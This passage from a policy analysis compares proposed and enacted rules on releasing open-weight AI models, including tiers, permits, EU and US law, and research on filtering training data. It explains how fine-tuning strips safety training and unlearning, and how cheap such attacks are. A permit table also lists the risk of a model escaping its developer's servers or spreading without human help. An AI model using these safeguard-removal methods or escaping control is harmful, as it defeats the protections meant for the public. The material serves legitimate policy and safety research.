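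Gladstone's proposal and the Center's bill differ considerably on open weights, though they are much closer on the agency and its powers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be in Gladstone's example Tier 3, and its developer would have to protect the weights. Under the Center's bill, the same model would start in the medium-concern tier, and its developer could publish it without a permit unless it did too well on the monthly tests. The bill would also bar the agency from automatically refusing all open-source applications, which is incompatible with the ban Gladstone wanted the government to consider.

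### A flat rule for the highest tier

Toh and Jain's 2026 access model has a simpler rule, which is that developers should not release Tier 3 systems as open weights. Tiers 1 and 2 exist partly to preserve the benefits of openness, including independent auditing, less dependence on a few large providers, and economic value that spreads beyond the established companies.

Toh and Jain base the rule on other people's ability to modify a released model without the developer's help or knowledge. A regulator therefore has to ask whether anyone can control the modified versions, as well as whether the model was safe at release. If the model is powerful, nearly always nobody will be able to control them, so hearing individual applications would achieve little. The rule is easier to administer than the Center's scoring system, but a model placed in Tier 3 by mistake could not be published until someone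 corrected its tier.

Some proposals would prohibit superintelligence outright. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public.

### The Future of Life Institute's Senate recommendations

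In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, responded with detailed recommendations in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The paper proposes that the developer of an advanced general-purpose system must prove that the system is safe, secure and of net benefit to the public before releasing it.

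The institute would use several triggers, any one of which would be enough to require an independent audit and a licence for distribution. Its examples are:

- more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute;
- more than 100 billion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights;
- more than 2 trillion tokens, or text fragments, of training data;
- a score above a set level on a test of capability or risk.

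The institute favours several triggers because any single measure will miss some dangerous models and developers can design around it. But as written, the example thresholds would also cover many modest models. A model with 1 billion weights, small enough for a laptop, would need an audit and a licence if it were trained on slightly more than 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the compute trigger. The institute wants lighter requirements for less capable systems, so Congress would presumably have to raise the data threshold or apply it only alongside another measure.

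Two further recommendations deal specifically with open weights. First, advanced open-weight systems should be tested thoroughly in environments secure enough for their level of risk, because testers who succeed in corrupting a model have created a dangerous one that must not leak. For the most powerful systems, and any that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the institute supports a special government testing facility.

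Second, the developer should be legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to prevent others from retraining the model for illegal activities, and liable for the resulting harm if it fails to do so. This stops short of a ban, since a developer that had taken every reasonable measure could still publish. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable when, as Casper and colleagues argue, enough fine-tuning defeats any known safeguard. A court could decide that a developer met its duty by using the best available methods, or that publishing a dangerous model without an effective safeguard was itself unreasonable. Under the second ruling, the recommendation would work much like a ban.

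The institute's other liability proposals would make publication even riskier. It wants strict liability for developing the most advanced systems, and joint and several liability for harm from advanced general-purpose systems. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares from them. If an anonymous person fine-tunes a published model and uses it for a crime, the victim will probably sue the original developer, who may never find the person who owes the rest. A well-funded company might therefore decide not to publish even after passing the audit and getting its licence.

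A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball defines anyone who substantially changes the weights of an existing model as the developer of the new version. That person would then have a developer's duties for the modified model. This is fairer to the original publisher, but it gives victims little help if the modifier is anonymous or has no money.

### The Centre for Future Generations' graded access

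The Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary* wants access to narrow gradually as risk increases. Özcan and colleagues divide release into four possibilities:

- Most models remain open to everyone.
- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers may download its weights after checks.
- Other researchers may work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting a copy of the weights.
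- If a developer cannot release a model safely by any of these routes, it does not release the model.

The scheme sets no compute figures or test scores. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Setting thresholds would be difficult even within one field. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools and found that these tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen autonomously. RAND studied general language models and warned they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought a would-be attacker still needed considerable expertise, but a regulator who read only one report might choose a very different threshold from one who read only the other.

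Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies now make these decisions separately. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra protections to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, an updated open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. This shows that one company can publish a model about as capable in general as one that another company keeps closed with extra protections. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous.

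Verified downloads are modeled on how medical data is shared. Researchers must apply to use the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data, and must protect what they receive. This arrangement suits AI less well if the main danger is a single public copy. If 200 laboratories hold a model's weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Verified access would therefore work best with few recipients, or for models whose eventual leak would be tolerable. Sandboxes avoid this problem because researchers never hold the weights, but they limit the experiments researchers can do.

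The Centre for Future Generations adds in a shorter article, *Can open weight models ever be safe*, that verified users might get some weights only for approved purposes. It accepts that applying the medical approach to AI would need careful new design. Someone would also have to pay for the checks and the computing, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to contribute.

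### Advocates who would wait

These proposals are unusual among AI safety organisations. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that most have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose policies would rule out open models present this as a side effect. Industry has been more active, in support of open weights. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed them in a public letter in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

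The essay's author is also neutral and would not restrict publication yet. He expects governments to ignore warnings about criminal misuse but to react quickly, perhaps excessively, to the first serious incident. If criminals use open models for hacking that causes expensive damage, he expects a ban to follow without much effort from safety advocates. He therefore thinks advocates should save their political influence for dangers that might give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He admits that this could fail for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that the first AI-assisted attack might be very large.

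A ban that came only after a disaster would also leave the attackers' model in circulation. It may still prevent the worst cases if the models published by then can cause only limited harm, but it will come too late if they can already help someone cause a catastrophe.

### The proposals compared

Gladstone and the Future of Life Institute give their compute figures as examples, whereas the Center for AI Policy wrote its figures into a bill.

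| Proposal | Trigger | Rule on weights | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's plan, 2024 (Harris and colleagues) | Compute, with example tiers from 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, or 70% on MMLU for Tier 3 | Consider outlawing publication for powerful models, with possible prison terms | Less powerful models; the regulator could raise the compute threshold as evidence of safety improves |
| Tiered access model, 2026 (Toh and Jain) | Compute or capability, whichever gives the higher tier | No open-weight release in Tier 3 | Tiers 1 and 2 keep the benefits of openness |
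| Model bill, 2024 (Center for AI Policy) | Dangerous capability, closeness to the frontier, or 80% on a designated benchmark | Permits needed in the high-concern tier | Existing systems; no automatic refusal of open-source applicants |
| Senate recommendations, 2024 (Future of Life Institute) | Any one of several measures, such as 10²⁵ FLOP or 2 trillion fragments of training data | Secure testing, an audit and a licence, plus liability for failing to prevent harmful retraining | Lighter requirements for less capable systems |
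| Graded access, 2025 (Özcan and colleagues) | Safety thresholds, not yet defined | Verified downloads or sandboxes above the threshold; no release if neither is safe | Most models stay open, and existing low-risk models need not be withdrawn |

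## Do any laws or bills before legislatures tie open release to tier?

The European Union's AI Act ties openness to tier but doesn't ban anyone from publishing weights. It gives open-source models several exemptions but withdraws most of them from the most powerful models. The United States has gone less far. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made it legally risky to publish the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to file a report when they release weights and would let the government block a release in an emergency. Neither the EU nor Congress has adopted a publication permit like the one in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

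### The EU AI Act

The Act treats general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products, separately from the products themselves. Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

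Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, exclude developers that charge for the model, allow only research use, or restrict use based on the size of the user. Meta sets such a size restriction by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate Llama licence. Article 54 also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

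Both exemptions end if a model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model does so if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its number of users.

Larkfield, the imaginary company that applied for permits under the Center's bill, trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it would. It could argue that its model exceptionally posed no systemic risk, but the Commission would decide. If the Commission disagreed, Larkfield would have all four of the ordinary duties and four more under Article 55:

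- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

Larkfield could then publish its weights without anyone's permission. If it neglected these duties, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did.

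The cybersecurity duty doesn't have to prevent publication. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply, ends the security measures for a model once its weights are public and there is nothing left to steal. The duty to reduce risks is harder for a publisher to meet. Developers that sign the code agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and to withhold or restrict it if the risks are too high. A safeguard that anyone can remove by fine-tuning shouldn't count for much in that decision. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused, but a company that refuses must still satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

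For a sufficiently dangerous model, the EU AI Act's duty to reduce risks could amount to a ban on open release. The developer would first judge whether the risks rule out open release, and the Commission would have to intervene if it disagreed. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

The Commission's guidelines make people who modify a published model responsible for the new version only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which for Larkfield's model would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Few people who fine-tune a model use nearly that much. The rule protects small developers, but it means Larkfield's own assessment may be the only one that covers what others could turn the model into.

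### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In an early version of the bill, the shutdown had to include all copies of the model and all models derived from it. Open-source developers objected that they could never comply once they had published the weights.

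Senator Wiener responded with an amendment. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run and any copies or derivatives that the developer controlled, so the duty did not apply to copies of the weights that others had downloaded.

Some opponents kept raising the objection after the amendment. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers would hesitate to build on models that a "kill switch" might delete, although the bill no longer required anyone to delete downloaded models. Her broader concern about open models was better founded, because the amendment left the bill's other duties in place.

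The bill's most important duty was to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. A developer could not make a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable such harm. The bill counted a fine-tuned version as a derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million, in which case the person doing the fine-tuning became responsible for a new model.

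The bill set a very high threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning, for shifting responsibility away from the original developer. The fine-tuning of Qwen that Howard describes took about 0.03% of the original training time. The same share of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of that threshold. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for nearly all the low-compute changes that remove safeguards. "Reasonable care" might still have allowed a release if the developer had tested what such changes could do and found little danger, but a developer that found serious danger would have had to keep the weights private.

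The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly to the tier, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms apply to any rule that relies on compute alone, including one for closed models.

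California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It has the same compute threshold and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement, and a developer that makes the required disclosures may publish its weights.

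### Federal policy in 2024 and 2025

While California was debating SB 1047, NTIA advised the federal government to wait and prepare. Its July 2024 report proposed a cycle of three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support research and testing, and track indicators of particular risks in both open and closed models.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would set thresholds for those indicators and compare the evidence with them.
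3. **Act if necessary.** If the evidence crossed a threshold, the government could restrict access to the weights or choose another response.

Like a tiered law, NTIA's plan has thresholds, but reaching one would prompt the government to decide what to do, whereas a tiered law fixes the consequence in advance. The plan avoids locking in a rule while there is little evidence about marginal risk. However, it depends on officials continuing to gather evidence and reacting before someone publishes a dangerous model, and NTIA left the thresholds for later.

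In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had commissioned the report. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats open models mainly as an economic and diplomatic advantage. It argues that American open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, but leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. To encourage openness, it proposes giving startups and academics better access to computing power. It also asks NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models for danger a year earlier, to bring companies together to help smaller businesses adopt them.

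The plan still recommended that a center within the Commerce Department evaluate leading models for national security risks, but it did not make publication depend on the results.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting original training and later fine-tuning. It would not cover Larkfield's model, which would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members.

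The bill sorts developers, rather than models, into three tiers. A company's tier depends on what it and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
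| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; register; pay for an annual outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

Ranking developers spares small companies the highest costs, but two companies could publish equally dangerous models under different rules. A company that gives its models away may earn little. If it spent $3 billion on development over three years and earned $40 million, it would stay in the lowest tier. Meta could not benefit from this because revenue from its other businesses counts.

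A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous models possible with less than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to extend the act to cover them. The Center for AI Policy's bill was instead biased toward lowering its thresholds.

Registration is the closest the bill comes to a licence for developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, and it must also pay a fee. The bill gives officials no safety test to apply to the statement, so a developer that files correctly and pays can continue this work.

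### What the bill requires when a developer publishes weights

The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who download the weights can do all of these, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The definition excludes access that a developer gives mainly for building or evaluating the model, so the developer could send the weights to an outside tester without taking on the duties of deployment.

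The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk, and it lists "releasing a model weight" as one example. The clause matters most when a company has offered a model as a hosted service and later decides to publish the weights. The weights would be unchanged, but the company would have to publish a new report because the release changes what people can do with them.

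Some releases might not qualify. The definition covers only a change that "necessitates" an assessment, and a company might argue that releasing a fairly weak model does not necessitate one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the law passed to write criteria that could settle this.

The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and include the results of risk assessments the developer made under its risk-management plan. But only large and very large developers must have such a plan. A developer in the lowest tier could therefore publish its weights with a report that doesn't assess catastrophic risk, even though the bill gives release as an example of a change that calls for such an assessment.

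No official has to approve the report, and the developer may publish it with the weights. Penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations encourage honest disclosure, but outsiders might get no chance to object before the release.

Two provisions make the bill more permissive toward open weights than the advocacy drafts. A large developer's plan must cover the security of its "nonpublic" weights, so publishing a model doesn't breach the duty to protect it, whereas it would in the higher tiers of Gladstone's plan. Very large developers must also satisfy a verifier that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and they can count the benefits of openness.

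The verifier recommends corrections but cannot veto a release. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them, although regulations under it could require corrective action. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but by then the weights may already be public.

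A person who fine-tunes someone else's published model might also have duties. The compute count includes "the original training run" as well as later modifications, so a version made for $200 from a model above 10²⁶ operations could itself be a frontier model. It is less clear whether its maker would be a frontier developer, since that definition refers to an entity that trained a model using that much computing power. If the original run counts toward the maker's total, thousands of hobbyists might have to publish reports. It seems more likely that only the maker's own computing counts, but then the modified versions could circulate with no report.

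### Emergency orders

Section 8, the strongest power in the bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. These include a model's help with a biological weapon, but the definition excludes information that people can already get from sources other than AI models.

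An order may restrict "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore forbid a company to publish a model's weights while letting it keep selling the hosted version. An order can also depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, so it could permit publication once they are. For the model it covers, such an order would work much like the bans and permits in the advocacy drafts.

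The order would start as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment. Suppose the Secretary serves one on 1 March. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after at most 45 days, on 15 April. If the Secretary has not issued a final order with written findings by then, the developer may publish. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

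Unlike in a licensing regime, the burden is on the government, because the order lapses and the developer can go ahead if officials do nothing. But the courts would give the Secretary considerable freedom. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, and a judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's draft bill would have required a judge's approval first.

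Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would do much less about weights that are already public. It applies to modified versions of the model, including those made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A hosting site that kept distributing the files after learning of the order might be bound, but an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the model and works alone would not be.

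The order would have to come before publication to be fully effective, but the bill doesn't guarantee the Secretary any warning. Warning is most likely for models from very large developers, whose verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Large developers must report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, and those reports might also reveal a problem. If the developer is in the lowest tier, the Secretary might not learn of the model until it is available to download.

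### Changes after July 2026

The House received the bill on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and told an industry conference that the bill might become part of a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest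 in frontier AI rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress.

Trahan outlined her revisions on 19 November. One would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, whereas verifiers can only advise. If corrections could include keeping the weights private, officials might be able to stop a release without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. It is unclear whether they could, because she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

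Another of Rep. Trahan's revisions would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, so a state might be free to require a permit for publication. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The audit clause also mentions requirements to get "approval" as a condition of releasing a model, so it would probably have blocked a state from adopting its own version of the Center for AI Policy's permits.

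California, New York and Illinois have not tied open release to tier. According to Broadband Breakfast, California and New York require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal, the most restrictive idea in Congress, is still only an outline. It would have the government test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release. Companies would need to renew their charters every 10 years, and those worth at least $1 billion would need the approval of Congress. Federal inspectors could also order emergency shutdowns, which raises the same difficulty as the early version of SB 1047 if a company has already published its weights.

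The White House has considered restrictions based on a model's origin. In July 2026 it favoured bans on specific Chinese open models over a blanket ban, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The stated reason was national security, although The Decoder notes that recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were far behind the leading Western ones on tests of hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act would leave room for such bans. It would require the federal government to use an emergency order to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but not to ban one on other grounds, such as espionage.

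These plans prompted the technology industry's July letter in support of open weights, which Google DeepMind also signed. According to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, the letter accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but argued that a ban would drive innovation overseas. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and the *Times* reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models despite signing the letter.

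## Can an open-weight model meet the conditions of a high-tier permit?

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, the developer of a model with a known dangerous capability probably could not get a permit to publish its weights, because the developer would score nothing on several factors that assume it still controls the model after release. The developer of a model that is high-concern only because it is near the frontier would have a better chance, depending on how the agency weighted the factors. Research on tamper resistance could raise a few of the scores. More limited releases could meet most of the conditions, but each gives up some of what makes open weights useful.

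### Five failures out of eight

Mowshowitz concludes from the deployment factors in section 8(j) that open high-concern weights would have to be illegal. He lists seven factors because, he explains, he merged two of the bill's eight. By his count, an open release scores zero on traceability, on preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws, on controlling later changes, and on monitoring and shutdown. It also fails on alignment, because others can fine-tune the alignment away.

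The table applies the eight factors to the model trained by Larkfield, the imaginary company from the earlier example, first as a hosted service and then as a public download. The last column covers whether Larkfield could dispute Mowshowitz's count.

| Deployment factor | Hosted service | Open-weight release | Can Larkfield dispute the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Tests can provide good evidence, though some users get around refusals | Fails, because anyone can retrain the model | Partly, if its safeguards survive tampering |
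| Traceability | Accounts and logs identify users | Fails, because people can pass copies on | Partly, if the agency accepts tracing the model's outputs instead of its users |
| No use or reverse engineering in places without adequate laws | Larkfield can refuse customers there | Fails, because the file works anywhere | Hardly |
| No added risk from later changes | Larkfield controls fine-tuning and plug-ins | Fails, because Larkfield controls neither | Partly, if harmful changes are difficult to make |
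| Monitoring and shutdown | Larkfield can do both | Fails, because Larkfield can do neither for other people's copies | Hardly |
| Danger of advancing AI capabilities | Depends on the model | Depends on the model and its modified versions | Not counted as a failure |
| Danger of surviving or spreading without human help | Depends on the model, which would first have to escape Larkfield's servers | Depends on the model, whose weights are already public | Not counted as a failure |
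| Danger of direct catastrophe | Depends on the model and Larkfield's filters | Depends on what the model can do without filters | Not counted as a failure |

The alignment score depends on which conditions the agency considers plausible. Larkfield could argue that the agency should judge only the weights Larkfield publishes and hold other people responsible for the versions they make. This argument is weak because people routinely fine-tune published models, and deliberate removal of safeguards is one of the conditions a publisher should expect.

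A better argument is that the hosted version doesn't deserve full credit either. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that people can also remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it or by distillation (training another model on its outputs). The article concludes that developers should install safeguards even if someone may remove them. An examiner could therefore give Larkfield some credit for removable safeguards, though less than for the hosted version, where Larkfield can notice an attack and close the account.

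Larkfield could also point out that the draft restricts later changes. Under section 15(c), using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour with a penalty of six months to a year. That might deter a university or company from modifying the model without permission, but it would have little effect on an anonymous user, particularly one who already intends to commit a more serious crime.

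The monitoring and shutdown factor is the hardest to satisfy, because Larkfield could not reach private copies. Other proposals have the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. The government could block a release of weights, but could not reverse it once people had downloaded copies.

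Mowshowitz's count may be too generous to open release, because he doesn't count the last three factors as failures. Publication can lower those scores too, since users can run the model without the filters that screen requests on a hosted service. An examiner who tested both the hosted and open versions could therefore score the open one lower on all eight factors.

Larkfield would not benefit from using Howard's distinction between release and deployment to avoid these factors. It could argue that publishing weights is only a release, so the agency should apply the factors for weights in section 8(h) and ignore those for deployment. But an open release fails three of the four factors for weights, all but the one on how dangerous the weights are, whereas it fails five of the eight factors overall.

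### Whether the permit would amount to a ban

A permit requirement is a ban in practice if no applicant can meet the permit's conditions. Whether an open-weight model could meet them here depends on scoring rules that the agency has not yet written.

If the agency gives each deployment factor equal weight, an open release that scores zero on five factors and full marks on the other three gets 3 out of 8, or 38%. The agency must also consider the four general factors that apply to every permit, such as the applicant's record of forecasting what its systems can do. If Larkfield gets full marks on those, its score rises to 7 out of 12, or 58%. If the agency uses only the deployment factors but triples the weight of the three on danger, the score is 9 out of 14, or 64%. A pass mark of 60% would stop the release under the first two methods and allow it under the third.

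The agency could also require a minimum score on each factor. A minimum for shutdown would exclude every open release, whatever its other scores. Section 8(k), which forbids automatic determinations and requires the agency to weigh benefits fairly, would matter most here. Larkfield could argue that a minimum no open release can reach amounts to an automatic refusal. The draft makes it hard for a court to overturn a strict scoring rule, but it allows a challenge if the agency has exceeded its authority, and Larkfield's argument would be a reasonable basis for one.

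Mowshowitz doesn't want officials to award permits by score, such as for meeting seven criteria out of ten. He would prefer well-defined safety and security requirements, partly because he worries about companies spending heavily on a system without knowing what would secure approval. Fixed requirements would give developers more certainty, but if one of them was the ability to shut a system down, the law would openly ban the publication of high-concern weights. The discretion he criticises could let officials approve an open-weight model despite its developer's inability to shut it down.

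The Center for AI Policy probably expected few approvals of open-weight models. Eleven days before the Center launched the bill, its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The comment doesn't settle how an examiner should treat every high-concern model, since that tier includes some that are merely close to the frontier and may not be high-risk.

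A panel could reasonably approve publication of an open-weight model if tests on deliberately corrupted versions found little danger. It could decide that being able to shut the model down mattered less because there would be little reason to do so. Another panel with the same evidence could refuse, since the draft doesn't say how much weight to give the benefits of openness.

This discretion also creates a safety problem, because the agency would choose each panel at random and a developer needs only one approval to publish. Mowshowitz asks what should happen when a refused applicant resubmits, and thinks there is no easy answer if panels are random. Suppose Larkfield has a 10% chance with any one panel and the panels decide independently. If it applies five times, its chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real panels would probably know about the earlier refusals, so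 this figure overstates the risk. Requiring new evidence with each application would help.

Supporters of the draft can also reply that every meaningful review bans something. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will have no force unless the government bans dangerous models that fail them. This is a good defence of refusing a model that tests show to be dangerous, but it doesn't justify refusing a harmless one just because its developer can't shut down other people's copies.

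### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

In 2024, Mowshowitz asked supporters of open weights for even the start of a plan to achieve the bill's aims without its restrictions, and wrote that this seemed impossible even in theory. Researchers have since made some progress by changing what a model initially learns.

Earlier methods tried to make a finished model safer by training it to refuse requests or by using "unlearning" to suppress particular knowledge. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when it handles harmful material. But these methods mostly left the knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning typically recovered it within several hundred steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights.

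O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before training began, using biology as their test case. They worked at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. A keyword search checked every document in the training data and cleared more than 90% of them. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In another version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

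They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion text fragments. They tested the models on questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% by guessing. So the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that didn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their performance on unrelated subjects showed no decline.

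The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods could. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge either. This is useful for open models because most people who adapt them don't intend to weaken their safeguards.

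### The limits of the result

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers note that a person who can find the information could also use it without the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a novice may find a paper and still need a model to explain it.

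They also doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Their attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The biology test used in the experiment is part of a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably require more expertise. If so, filtering would stop an amateur more reliably than a government. The researchers don't know how much effort an attacker would need to assemble a useful dataset, and they leave that question to later work.

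The models were also small and weak. By the usual rule of thumb, training one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about one forty-fourth of the draft's threshold for medium concern. Larkfield's model used roughly 1,300 times as much compute as one of these models. A much more capable model might infer missing facts from the biology it was trained on. The experiment cannot show whether it would, and the researchers call for tests on larger models. They add that someone may find a stronger attack than theirs.

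O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Hacking may be a difficult case, because a model learns much of the skill from the same material that makes it good at programming. A developer could probably remove specific attack manuals, but could not remove everything useful to an attacker without making the model a poor programmer.

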